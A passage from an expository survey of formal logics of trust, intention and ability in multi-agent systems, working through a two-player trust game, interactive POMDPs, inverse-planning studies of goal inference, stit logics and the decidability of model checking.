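and her probability for the 20–20 outcome rises to 0.45. But this requires her to know Bob's threshold and his prior about her, which is a lot to know about someone whose goals she can't see.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Alice has to reason about what Bob believes to predict him. If her behaviour also depended on her beliefs about Bob, he would have to reason about those too, and the regress could go on forever. In the trust game, it stops quickly because an active Alice invests with probability 0.9 whatever she believes about Bob.

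*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker sees only part of the state and acts on a probability distribution over the rest. Its *interactive* POMDP replaces the physical state s with a pair (s, m), where m is a model of the other agent. Some models are simple, such as a fixed probability for each action. Others, called intentional, contain the other agent's payoffs, what it can do and observe, and its beliefs, which can include beliefs about the planner. With an intentional model, the planner predicts the other agent's action by working out which one would be best given those beliefs and payoffs.

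In one example game, an agent faces two doors. Opening the door that hides a prize gains it 10 points, and opening the one that hides a tiger loses it 100. Listening loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's side with 85 percent accuracy. If the agent cares only about its next move, it should open a door once it is more than 90 percent sure where the tiger is. After two growls from the left, an agent playing alone is 97 percent sure, so it opens the right-hand door. In the two-player version, the game places the tiger at random again whenever either player opens a door. If the second player opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is, and the agent should be only 85 percent sure. Opening the right-hand door would then lose it 6.5 points on average, so it should listen again.

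The agent therefore needs to know whether the other player has opened a door. It hears creaks with 90 percent accuracy, and it can also work out what the other player is likely to do given what that player has heard. An ordinary POMDP can only treat the other player as noise, for instance by giving each door a fixed 10 percent chance of opening each turn, and it can't learn from the player's behaviour that this figure is wrong.

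Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume, much as Huang and colleagues do, that no agent can directly observe another's model or directly change it by acting. Alice can affect Bob's beliefs only by doing something he can observe. Unlike Huang and colleagues' framework, an interactive POMDP doesn't store intentions. It recalculates the other agent's best action at each step and gives equally good actions the same probability, so it can't represent the agent having settled on one of them. The other agent's payoffs are also fixed, so an investor can't become an opportunist. But an interactive POMDP derives the probabilities of actions from beliefs and payoffs, whereas Huang and colleagues have to stipulate that an active Alice invests nine times out of ten. An agent's payoffs can also depend on the other agent's model, so Bob could care whether Alice trusts him.

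The other agent's beliefs include beliefs about the first agent, which include beliefs about the other agent, and so on. In general, a computer can only approximate the result of updating these infinitely nested beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore cut off the nesting at a finite level. In the trust game, a level-0 Alice would treat Bob's behaviour as noise. A level-1 Bob would have a probability distribution over level-0 Alices with various beliefs and payoffs, and a level-2 Alice would have one over level-1 Bobs. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) compares these nested beliefs to the hierarchical priors of Bayesian statistics, where the parameters of one distribution have their own distribution.

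Each level of nesting multiplies the work, because to predict an agent one level down, the planner has to solve that agent's planning problem, which in turn involves its beliefs about others. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) describes inference and planning as each requiring the other. If the planner considers at most M models at each level, it has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs for level l. With ten models and three levels, this is about a thousand problems, each of which may be hard. According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015), the best earlier result for problems without special structure was a method that found good solutions for five agents in total.

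The cut-off also reduces accuracy, because an agent that reasons to level 2 may fail to predict an opponent that reasons to level 3. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that no finite level removes this problem, because a perfectly optimal agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself, and this self-reference leads to an impossibility result similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Huang and colleagues avoid most of this by making the preference functions part of the model. Their logic can express what Bob believes about Alice's beliefs, but the calculation uses her actual preference function. It therefore treats Bob as if he knew that she gives him a 1/2 chance of being an investor, and was uncertain only about what she has observed and what her own goals are. They note that a more ideal treatment would need preferences over preferences, but leave this out at an early stage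 of the framework. Some beliefs still depend on histories of unlimited length, which makes verification undecidable in general.

### How people infer goals

Bob's update needs the probability that an active or passive Alice would invest. In most situations nobody can look up such a number, and an observer has to work out how someone with a given goal would behave. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people do this by assuming that others plan roughly rationally, and then reasoning backwards from actions to goals:

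P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

This is the same rule as Bob's, except that a planner supplies the first factor on the right. In their mazes, an agent receives a penalty for each step until it reaches its goal, so it should take the shortest path. A parameter β determines how reliably it does so. If an agent had only two options and one took one more step, it would choose the shorter one 88 percent of the time with β = 2, but only 62 percent with β = 0.5.

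In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a 17-by-9 grid with three marked goals, A, B and C. Baker and colleagues varied the position of C, the dot's path, and whether the wall in the middle had a gap. This gave 36 conditions and 99 animations, each stopping before the dot reached a goal. Participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, which used 95 animations, another 16 people saw the longest version of each path and rated which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with three inverse-planning models and a simple rule of thumb.

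| Model | Assumption about the goal | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | It never changes | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| M2 | It may change after any step | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| M3 | It never changes, but there may be a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| H | It is probably whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

M2 did best in both experiments. People's ratings also showed a kind of counterfactual reasoning. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap, people considered B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The same path around a solid wall did not make B seem less likely.

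The rule of thumb comes close to M2 in the first experiment, where all four models make similar predictions for most of the animations. The best evidence for inverse planning comes from the animations where their predictions differ. In some of these, the dot's latest moves suited A and B equally well, but its earlier detour favoured A. The rule of thumb predicted about equal ratings for the two goals, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as M2 predicted, so they took the whole path into account.

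The second experiment is weaker evidence about whether people expect goals to change. M1 and M3 make the same prediction at every point along a given path, so they were bound to do badly once participants' answers varied from point to point. The task also encouraged participants to vary their answers. The instructions said that scientists were unsure how the moving figures, described as aliens, decided where to go, and participants had to rate which goal an alien had "in mind" at a particular moment. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have made people more likely to infer that goals had changed.

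Like Huang and colleagues' model, M2 treats the goal as a hidden state that can change without any physical event. M2's "goal" is the dot's current destination, which is closer to what Huang and colleagues call an intention. Because goals can change, old evidence counts for less. If Alice switches goals between rounds with probability 0.1, Bob's belief of 6/7 falls to 6/7 × 0.9 + 1/7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.79 before her next move.

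The experiments tested what people attribute to others and don't show that people's own minds contain such states. They also measured how well participants' judgments agreed with a model, not whether those judgments were right. The participants could see the whole maze and knew the three possible destinations, so their task was easier than Bob's, who has to judge an attitude towards investment from a single decision. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to goals that concern another agent, such as helping or hindering someone trying to climb a hill. Sharing 40 dollars with Alice is closer to this kind of goal than to reaching a destination in a maze.

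### Where priors come from, and what happens when they are wrong

According to Huang and colleagues, preference functions may come from experience, personal preferences or social norms, and an agent without information can use a uniform distribution, as Alice does when she assigns 1/2 to each of Bob's possible goals. But the probabilities in a uniform distribution depend on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. If the model had two kinds of opportunist, one greedy and one short of money, an equally ignorant Alice would give Bob only a 1/3 chance of being an investor.

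Researchers can also estimate priors by fitting a model to people's judgments, as Baker and colleagues did. M2 fitted best when the probability of a goal change after each step was 0.25 in their first experiment and 0.65 in their second. The mazes were the same, so the best-fitting value, and perhaps people's expectations, depended on the task and its instructions. A prior estimated in one setting may therefore be wrong in another.

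A small error in the investor's prior can change the outcome of the trust game. He shares after Alice invests only if his prior that she is active is above 7/16, or about 0.44. With a prior of 1/2, his belief rises to 0.75 and he shares. With a prior of 0.4, it rises only to 2/3, so he keeps the money and Alice ends up with nothing. In a repeated game, further investments by Alice would eventually correct such an error, if she has the chance to make them and is willing to risk her money.

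Experience does not correct every error, however. Suppose Bob is an investor who shares in every round, while Alice's preference function stays fixed. After the first round, she is certain that he is an investor, because she believes that opportunists never share. But she still expects an investor to share only three times in four, even after a hundred rounds of sharing. The evidence changes her belief about his goal but not the 3/4, which she uses to interpret that evidence. To learn that the 3/4 is wrong, she would need either guards that describe Bob's rule or a model with several types of investor, some of whom share more reliably than others.

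This error can cost her money. If Alice cares only about her own payoff, investing is worthwhile when the chance that Bob shares is above 1/2, since she then expects more than the 10 dollars she already has. Suppose she knows that 60 percent of Bobs are investors. Investing would give her 12 dollars on average, but she calculates 0.6 × 3/4 × 20 = 9 dollars, so she withholds and never sees what Bob would have done.

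If Alice is certain that Bob is an opportunist and he shares, she has observed an action to which she gave probability zero. The belief formula then divides by zero, so her new belief is undefined. A modeller can prevent this by giving every legal goal and intention a positive probability, however small.

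## Ability, willingness and trust when behaviour is fixed

Suppose Alice has invested and Bob intends to keep the money. Under the deterministic behaviour assumption, the system is now a Markov chain in which agents have no choices, so Bob will keep the money with probability 1. Alice may still want to say that he could have shared it. Before investing, she may also want to know whether he is able to share and whether he is willing to. All of this seems to require that Bob has options.

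### Why strategic ability collapses

In game theory, an agent's ability is usually what it can guarantee whatever the other agents do. For an agent B and an outcome ψ, two numbers describe it:

- max-min(ψ) = sup over B's strategies of the inf over everyone else's strategies of Pr(ψ). This is the highest probability of ψ that B can guarantee.
- min-max(ψ) = inf over B's strategies of the sup over everyone else's strategies of Pr(ψ). This is the lowest ceiling that B can put on the probability of ψ.

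Huang and colleagues prove that the two numbers are equal under the deterministic behaviour assumption, because only one strategy profile is left and the sup and the inf are both taken over it. The table shows the effect on the outcome "Bob shares" once Alice has invested.

| | Highest probability the player can guarantee | Lowest ceiling the player can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, if his strategy is open | 1 | 0 |
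| Alice, if Bob's strategy is open | 0 | 1 |
| Either player, if Bob intends to share | 1 | 1 |
| Either player, if Bob intends to keep | 0 | 0 |

When Bob's strategy is open, we can see from the numbers that the outcome is up to him and not to Alice. When his intention fixes his strategy, "Bob can ensure that he shares" and "Alice can ensure that Bob shares" both mean the same as "Bob will share", so we can no longer use the operator to attribute an ability to a particular agent.

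### Changing the intention instead of the action

Huang and colleagues restore Bob's alternatives by asking what would happen if he had a different intention. They change only the entry for his intention in the state and calculate the probability in the resulting chain. The probability that he shares is 1 if the entry is *share* and 0 if it is *keep*, so he has no options within either chain, but he can choose between the chains by choosing his intention.

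Three operators express this. Let ρ be the history so far. An intention is legal if the model allows it and possible if the agent's cognitive strategy gives it positive probability.

- **Goal:** G_A φ is true after ρ if, for every goal set that A might adopt after ρ, φ is true once A has adopted it.
- **Intention:** I_A φ is true after ρ if, for every possible intention of A, φ is true once A has adopted it.
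- **Capability:** C_A φ is true after ρ if A has at least one legal intention such that φ is true once A has adopted it.

After Alice invests, they give the following results:

| Formula | Bob is an investor | Bob is an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| C_Bob (he is certain to share next) | true | true |
| C_Bob (he is certain to keep next) | true | true |
| I_Bob (he is certain to share next) | true | false |
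| I_Bob (he is certain to keep next) | false | true |

We can now say of the opportunist that he can share but won't, which the strategic operators could not express.

Despite its name, the intention operator describes what A would settle on if A reconsidered, whereas INTEND in Rao and Georgeff's belief-desire-intention logic describes what A has already settled on. Suppose that in a repeated game Bob currently intends to share, but would switch to *keep* with probability 0.1 if he reconsidered. INTEND(does(share)) is true, because Bob shares in every world he is committed to. But I_Bob (he is certain to share next) is false, because *keep* is one of the intentions he might adopt. If he currently intends to keep but would certainly choose to share on reconsidering, the INTEND formula is false and the I_Bob formula is true.

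The modeller can describe Bob's present intention by adding a label to the states or by using the ordinary probability operator, which assumes that everyone's mental state stays the same. With this operator, "Bob will share next with probability 1" is true if he currently intends to share.

The intention operator also can't distinguish aims from side effects. If every intention the dental patient might adopt includes a filling, and every filling hurts, then I_patient (she will be in pain) is true.

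Huang and colleagues themselves misdescribe the operator in one example, reading it as "Bob has *a* possible intention" that ensures the outcome. The slip is harmless there because Bob has only one possible intention. The formula ¬I_A ¬φ expresses that at least one possible intention leads to φ.

Adopting a new goal set does not change the agent's intention, and only the intention affects behaviour. Adding G_Bob to a formula about Bob's physical actions therefore makes no difference. Finding out how a change of goals would affect those actions requires nesting the operators. G_Bob I_Bob φ means that φ is true whatever goals Bob adopts and whatever intention he then forms.

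### Competence and disposition

Alice doesn't know whether Bob is an investor, so she can't tell which column of the last table applies. Huang and colleagues handle this with two kinds of trust, which they take from a theory by the cognitive scientists Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi. *Competence trust* is A's belief that B is able to do something, and *disposition trust* is A's belief that B is willing to do it. In the model, their values are:

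CT_A,B(ψ) = Σ_ρ be_A(ρ) × max over B's legal intentions x of Pr(ψ if B adopts x after ρ)

DT_A,B(ψ) = Σ_ρ be_A(ρ) × min over B's possible intentions x of Pr(ψ if B adopts x after ρ)

Here be_A(ρ) is A's belief that the actual history is ρ. Competence trust assumes that B adopts the best intention it is allowed to have, and disposition trust assumes that B adopts the worst one it might have. If A could see the whole state, it would assign probability 1 to one history, and the two kinds of trust would reduce to the capability and intention operators.

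Suppose an active Alice has just invested and wonders whether Bob will share. She still assigns probability 1/2 to Bob being an investor, because she learns nothing about his goal from her own investment.

| | If Bob is an investor | If Bob is an opportunist | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disposition trust | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Belief that he will share | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

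Alice's competence trust is 1 because *share* is legal for both investors and opportunists. Her disposition trust is 1/2 because an investor can only intend to *share* and an opportunist can only intend to *keep*. Her belief is lower because it uses her preference function instead of Bob's actual strategy. Huang and colleagues calculate the belief one step later than the two trust values, after Bob has formed an intention that Alice can't see.

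Their preprint swaps the two intermediate values for disposition trust, giving 0 for the investor and 1 for the opportunist. The average is still 1/2 because Alice considers the two types equally likely. If she thought 60 percent of Bobs were investors, the swap would change the average from 0.6 to 0.4.

Disposition trust is very cautious. If Bob were an investor who adopted *share* 99 times out of 100 and *keep* otherwise, he would contribute 0 to the average, just as an opportunist does. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend intention strategies that are pure or nearly pure. Under their definitions, competence and disposition trust can differ even when every legal intention is possible. If both of Bob's intentions are legal and possible, competence trust is 1 because it takes the maximum over the two, and disposition trust is 0 because it takes the minimum. Huang and colleagues write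 that the two measures differ only if some legal intentions are not possible, but this doesn't follow from their definitions.

The formulas above are for claims that trust is *at least* some value; for claims that it is *at most* some value, the maximum and minimum swap. Alice's competence trust that Bob will share is therefore at least 1 and also at most 0. Both claims hold because Bob is able to share and also able not to. Competence trust is thus a range, and the usual statement that Alice trusts Bob "100 percent" gives only its upper end.

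Competence trust also depends on B's opportunity to act, not only on B's competence. Before Alice has moved, her competence trust that Bob will *eventually* share is 0.9 if she is active and 0.3 if she is passive, because even with his best intention he can share only if she invests. Her trust is low when she is passive even though she has no doubts about Bob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes *general* from *specific* ability. A trained tennis player without a racket has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she lacks the opportunity. Competence trust measures something closer to specific ability.

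The definitions work only if intentions restrict behaviour. In their general version, without the deterministic behaviour assumption, Huang and colleagues replace Pr(ψ) with the probability of ψ that the *truster* can guarantee against all strategies of the other agents. Taken literally, this includes strategies that don't fit the intention Bob has just adopted. Alice's trust that he will share would then be 0 in both senses, because he could still keep the money after any change of intention.

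### Using facts that Alice cannot see

Disposition trust is supposed to be Alice's attitude, but it depends on which intentions are actually possible for Bob, and she can't observe his mind. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, but point out that the definition uses only the set of Bob's possible intentions, not their probabilities. However, if his strategy is pure, as they recommend, the set contains only one intention, so knowing the set means knowing his whole strategy.

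Huang and colleagues also describe a more realistic alternative that replaces Bob's possible intentions with Alice's preference function. In the trust game, it gives 3/8, the same as her belief that he will share, so disposition trust adds nothing to belief in this example. The alternative would also require preferences over preferences to express what Bob believes about Alice's trust. Huang and colleagues leave these out, so they keep the simpler definition.

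Disposition trust makes more sense as the trust Alice would have if she knew how each type of Bob forms his intentions but not which type he is. The difference between 1/2 and 3/8 is then how much she underestimates him.

This interpretation is useful for an outside analyst, but it doesn't help Alice decide. She has only her belief of 3/8, which is below the 1/2 needed to make investing worthwhile. In their 2017 version, Huang and colleagues suggest that Alice could invest only if her disposition trust is at least 0.7. She would need to know Bob's rule to apply this test to her trust, but not to her belief.

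### Dependence

Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory also covers *dependence*. A depends strongly on B if A needs B to achieve something, and weakly if A is merely better off relying on B.

In the 2019 version, A strongly depends on B for ψ at level q if exactly one of these statements is true:

- A believes ψ with probability at least q.
- A's competence trust in B for ψ is at least q.

If B may keep its present intention, competence trust can't be lower than belief, because the maximum includes that intention. Strong dependence therefore means that ψ is currently too unlikely, but B could make it likely enough. Huang and colleagues also want to cover the reverse case, in which ψ is likely enough unless B adopts a certain intention. Their formula doesn't cover it, because that would require using B's worst legal intention.

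Bob, for example, makes a profit whenever Alice invests. Before she moves, he believes he will make a profit with probability 0.7. If both of her intentions are legal, the best one raises this to 0.9, so he strongly depends on her for a profit with probability at least 0.8. He doesn't depend on her at level 0.6, which 0.7 already exceeds, or at level 0.95, which none of her intentions can achieve.

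By this definition, an agent can strongly depend on someone it doesn't need. Suppose Alice could wash the dishes herself, but neither she nor Bob intends to. She believes that the dishes will stay dirty and that Bob could wash them, so she strongly depends on him. Huang and colleagues mention another definition, without probabilities, that handles this case better. Under it, A depends on B only if B has one legal intention under which nothing A could intend would achieve the goal, and another under which A could achieve it. Alice doesn't depend on Bob in this sense, because she can wash the dishes whatever he intends.

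The 2017 definition of strong dependence used disposition trust instead of competence trust. Under that definition, a patient whose only dentist refused to treat her would not depend on him, although she plainly does. The definition of weak dependence also changed. In 2017, Huang and Kwiatkowska compared relying on B with doing nothing, while the 2019 version compares what A expects from B with the best result A could get by changing its own intention. If Alice can certainly wash the dishes herself and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Bob will, she is not better off relying on him.

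### Choice as branching: stit logics

Another approach, taken by logics of "seeing to it that" (*stit* logics), is to leave the agent's choice open. These logics come from the philosopher Nuel Belnap and his colleagues, and Müller, in *Introduction*, presents them as part of Belnap's work on indeterminism and free action. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, class them with theories that identify an action with its result. A stit formula therefore expresses what an agent brings about, but not how.

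*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) sets out the usual STIT models. Moments form a tree that branches towards the future, and a history is a complete path through it. At each moment, an agent's options divide the histories through that moment into non-overlapping groups. The agent chooses a group but not which of its histories occurs. At a given moment and history, "Bob sees to it that φ" is true if φ is true on every history in the group Bob has chosen.

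Suppose Alice has invested, and a payment from Bob can fail. Three histories pass through this moment:

| History | Bob's option | Bob sees to it that he shares | Bob sees to it that Alice is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| He shares and the payment arrives | share | yes | no |
| He shares and the payment fails | share | yes | no |
| He keeps the money | keep | no | no |

Even when the payment arrives, Bob has not seen to it that Alice is paid, because the payment fails on another history in the same group. In Huang and colleagues' model, we can say that he makes the payment 95 percent likely, but these stit models have no probabilities. The stit model does give "Bob could have shared" a direct reading. On the history where he keeps the money, sharing was another of his options at the same moment, so we don't have to imagine him with a different intention.

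In the version just described, everyone counts as seeing to it that two plus two is four, because this is true on every history. *Deliberative* stit excludes such cases by requiring that φ be false on at least one history through the moment, so choices range over contingent states of affairs (*The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, 2026).

If we turn the Markov chain into such a tree, then once Bob intends to keep the money, he keeps it on every remaining history. In the ordinary version, both Bob and Alice then see to it that he keeps it, while in the deliberative version nobody does. This is the same collapse of strategic ability as before. We can restore Bob's choice by starting the tree just before he forms his intention and giving him one option for each legal intention.

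The capability operator then resembles the stit statement that Bob *can* see to it that φ, but it holds other agents' intentions fixed, while a stit operator allows for everything they might do. Suppose Alice is active and hasn't moved yet. With her intention fixed, Bob can make it 90 percent likely that both players end up with 20 dollars by intending to share, so he is capable of this in Huang and colleagues' sense. In a stit logic, Bob can't see to it that the outcome has any positive chance, because Alice is free to withhold.

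### Intentions that do not determine actions

*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) adds knowledge, intentions and obligations to stit models. An intention is a set of situations that the agent aims at, and any two of an agent's intentions must overlap, which keeps them consistent. The agent intends φ if φ is true throughout one of these sets.

An agent has the same intentions on every history through a moment, so its intentions don't determine what it chooses. Bob can intend to share and still keep the money, a weakness of will that Huang and colleagues' model excludes. The drawback is that we can't predict his actions from his intentions. The side-effect problem also returns. If the patient knows that every filling hurts, she intends the pain, because she is in pain in every situation in which she has a filling.

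*Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) separates intention from action even further. It builds on interpreted systems, the framework of local and global states, and gives each agent a consistent set of statements that it intends to make true. This set is the same in every state and does not depend on anyone's strategies. A companion paper, *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (2023), summarises the idea as Alice trusting Bob with a task only if she can verify that he is able to do it and committed to doing it.

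Formally, agent i trusts a group to bring about φ if two conditions hold in every state that i can't distinguish from the actual one:

1. The group has a joint action that makes φ true in the next state, whatever the other agents do.
2. φ is consistent with the group's intentions.

The agents' strategies stay open, so what an agent can do remains distinct from what it will do. After Alice has invested, she knows that Bob can share, and she trusts him to do so unless this conflicts with his intentions. This formal condition is much weaker than the informal one, which requires Bob to intend the task. If Bob's only intention is to finish work early, sharing is consistent with it, so Alice trusts him to share even if he has never thought about it.

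Akintunde and colleagues also state that trusting a group doesn't imply trusting a larger group that contains it, since a new member may have conflicting intentions. This is plausible if φ must be consistent with *each* member's intentions, as they explain in words. However, their formula uses only the intentions that all members share, and a new member can't add to that set, so it can't create a conflict.

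Because Bob has the same intentions in every state, the model can't represent a case where Alice is unsure whether he is an investor or an opportunist. She may be uncertain about the physical situation, but not about what Bob wants. Akintunde and colleagues assume that group members declare their intentions publicly, which suits a team of machines with published tasks better than the trust game. They leave degrees of trust and plans with several steps to future work.

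| | Bob's alternatives | What his intention does | Can Alice be unsure of his intention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | other legal intentions | determines his action | yes, with probabilities |
| Ramírez Abarca | other options at the same moment | leaves his choice open | yes, but without probabilities |
| Akintunde and colleagues | other available actions | rules out trust in conflicting tasks | no |

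### Could Bob have shared?

Suppose Bob is an opportunist and has kept the money. Huang and colleagues' model supports the claim that he could have shared it, meaning that he would have done so if he had adopted another legal intention. This is similar to what philosophers call the conditional analysis of ability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried.

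According to *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, some compatibilists, who hold that free will is compatible with determinism, argue that determinism doesn't remove the ability to act otherwise, because this ability concerns only what we would have done had things been different. Incompatibilists reject such analyses, so they would not accept the capability operator as evidence that Bob had a real alternative, since his goal and strategy already settled what he would intend. A stit model does contain a real alternative, but only because the modeller put a second branch into the tree.

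There is also more than one way to imagine that Bob had intended to share. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of ‘Can’*, distinguish analyses that insert a "local miracle", which changes the event in question but not the past, from *backtracking* analyses, in which the past would have been different too. They defend a backtracking account of the ability to do otherwise. The capability operator works like a local miracle, because it replaces Bob's intention and keeps his goals and history, even if his strategy gives the new intention probability zero. On a backtracking reading, Bob would have intended to share only if he had been an investor, so we would be imagining a Bob with different goals.

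For judgements of responsibility, Ramírez Abarca's logic has the most to offer. It distinguishes three categories:

- **Causal responsibility:** the agent brought the outcome about.
- **Informational responsibility:** the agent also did so knowingly.
- **Motivational responsibility:** the agent did so knowingly and intentionally.

In his example, a defendant drove into a traffic officer and killed him, and the judge in the murder trial needs precise definitions because the verdict may lead to a death sentence. Each category also has a passive form, in which the agent lets something happen that it could, to some extent, have prevented. Whether the agent deserves blame depends on what it ought to have done, which the logic derives from the value of the histories that each option allows.

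Obligations also need alternatives. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* defines a strong kind of obligation that the agent could violate through its own behaviour. In the Markov chain, if Bob intends to share, he can't violate an obligation to share, so he has no obligation of this kind until we put his choice of intention back into the model.

Huang and colleagues' model includes beliefs, intentions and legal alternatives, but no obligations. Capability alone doesn't identify who is to blame. Before Alice moves, she and Bob may each be able to adopt a legal intention that would make her loss less likely, since she could become passive and he could intend to share. Akintunde and colleagues' definition is about whom to rely on for a task and doesn't cover who brought about an outcome.

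Schlosser, in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, separates the ability to do otherwise from the ability to *choose* to do otherwise, and gives a conditional account of both. Suppose a third type of Bob is a compulsive hoarder, who would share if he intended to but can't form that intention. If Alice can't tell him apart from the other Bobs, Huang and colleagues' rules don't let the modeller make *share* illegal for him, because legal intentions must be the same in all states that look alike to any agent. The modeller can only give *share* probability zero in his cognitive strategy, exactly as for an opportunist who could share but doesn't want to. Alice's competence trust in the hoarder is therefore still 1.

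## What can be verified, and at what cost

We have calculated every probability so far by hand, which is feasible for Alice and Bob but not for a system with thousands of states. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm automate these calculations and can check PCTL formulas on Markov chains.

The amount of computation depends heavily on the formula. For the full logic of Huang and colleagues, no algorithm can do it at all.

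### Checking a small chain

Suppose Alice has invested and is waiting for Bob to pay her. Each day, one of four things happens, with probabilities that depend on what he currently intends:

| Bob's intention | He pays | He changes his intention | He leaves with the money | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| share | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| keep | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Let x be the probability that Alice eventually gets her money if Bob now intends to share, and y the same probability if he intends to keep it. Each number has to agree with what can happen on the next day:

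x = 0.4 + 0.4x + 0.2y

y = 0.2x + 0.6y

The second equation gives y = x/2, and substituting this into the first gives x = 0.8 and y = 0.4. A model checker sets up one such equation for each state and solves them all together.

Once Bob has left with the money, the chain stays in that state forever, so that state's equation is just z = z, which is true of any number. The model checker therefore first finds all the states that cannot lead to payment and sets their probabilities to 0.

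For large chains, tools often approximate the solution by repeated substitution. If we start with x = y = 0, the right-hand side of the first equation gives x = 0.4, then 0.56, then 0.64, and so on towards 0.8. The first three values are the probabilities that Bob pays within one, two and three days.

A formula can contain another formula, and the model checker evaluates the inner one first. Take this example:

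*The probability is at least 0.9 that the game eventually reaches a state in which Alice's chance of getting her money is at least 0.5.*

The inner condition is true if Bob has paid or intends to share, and false if he intends to keep the money or has left. The model checker labels the states where it is true, then computes the probability of reaching a labelled state. If Bob intends to keep the money, this probability w satisfies w = 0.2 + 0.6w, so w = 0.5 and the whole formula is false in that state. The formula is true if he intends to share, because that state already has the label.

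The same procedure can check the capability operator, because the model checker only has to compare labels on states that differ in Bob's intention. The inner condition above is false when Bob intends to keep the money, but he is capable of making it true because *share* is legal.

This chain includes Bob's changes of mind. Huang and colleagues' temporal operators hold everyone's intentions fixed, so the same method would use a simpler chain for each intention.

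### Constant mental states

Huang and colleagues' first complexity result covers agents whose mental states never change. The system is then a Markov chain, so known results about Markov chains apply, even with the goal, intention and capability operators added. The cost depends on which version of the logic one uses:

- In the PCTL version, every temporal operator must come directly after a probability operator or a path quantifier. Model checking takes polynomial time.
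- In the PCTL* version, temporal operators can nest freely. Model checking is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time.

PCTL takes less computation to check because each part of a formula is true or false in a given state. The model checker can work through the parts one at a time, labelling the states where each is true. Each part requires at most searching the chain and solving a system of linear equations.

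This doesn't work for a PCTL* formula such as "the probability is at least 0.9 that Alice gets paid after every investment she makes", because whether she always gets paid depends on the whole path, not on one state. The standard method builds an automaton that tracks progress along the path, like the one for the robot that had to visit two rooms, and combines it with the chain. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but the algorithm can save memory by generating its states only as it needs them.

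"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, which already counts every combination of mental states and grows quickly with the number of agents.

### Why beliefs make verification undecidable

Huang and colleagues' full logic, PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), adds operators for beliefs and trust to the ones above. They prove that model checking it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula.

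In the repeated trust game, the difficulty is that Bob can have infinitely many different beliefs, so a model checker can't list them all. After m investments and n refusals by Alice, his odds that she is active are 2 × 3^m to 7^n, and no two combinations of m and n give the same odds.

A problem can be decidable even with infinitely many beliefs, and this game is easy to analyse. The proof uses probabilistic automata, for which a similar problem is known to be undecidable.

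A probabilistic automaton reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter has its own table of probabilities for moving between the automaton's states, some of which are accepting. The *emptiness problem* is to determine whether some word leaves the automaton in an accepting state with probability at least ε. No algorithm solves it for every automaton.

Huang and colleagues turn any such automaton into a system with one agent:

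1. The global state is a pair (a, q), where a is the last letter and q is the automaton's state.
2. At each step, the environment picks a letter, with all letters equally likely, and the automaton moves according to that letter's table.
3. The agent sees the letters but not q.

Suppose the agent has seen the word w. Every letter was equally likely whatever q was, so the agent's belief that q is an accepting state equals the probability that the automaton accepts w. The automaton therefore accepts some word with probability at least ε if and only if this formula is true: "there is a path on which the agent eventually believes, with probability at least ε, that q is an accepting state". An algorithm that could check this formula would solve the emptiness problem.

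A search through longer and longer words will eventually find one that raises the agent's belief to the threshold, if such a word exists. Suppose a letter takes the automaton from a non-accepting state to an accepting one half the time, and the automaton then stays there. Ten repetitions of that letter raise the agent's belief to 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. But if no word reaches the threshold, the search never ends, and in general there is no way to know when to stop. Huang and colleagues found that the undecidable cases arise when probability can flow back and forth between states, so that beliefs may rise and fall indefinitely.

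Probabilistic beliefs based on an unlimited memory are enough to make verification undecidable, even if the state records no goals or intentions. The system in this proof has neither, and it has only one possible action.

The same problem arises for intentions that depend on beliefs. In another proof, Huang and colleagues add an intention that the agent may adopt only if its belief that q is an accepting state is at least ε. An algorithm that could always determine whether the agent might ever adopt this intention would again solve the emptiness problem. So no general method can determine whether someone like Bob, who shares only if he is confident enough about Alice, could ever share.

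### A robot that is certain and wrong

The same difficulty affects robot programs. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) studies programs that choose actions by testing the robot's own probabilistic beliefs. Liu and Lakemeyer call their decidability result "strongly negative", though they identify a special case in which verification is decidable.

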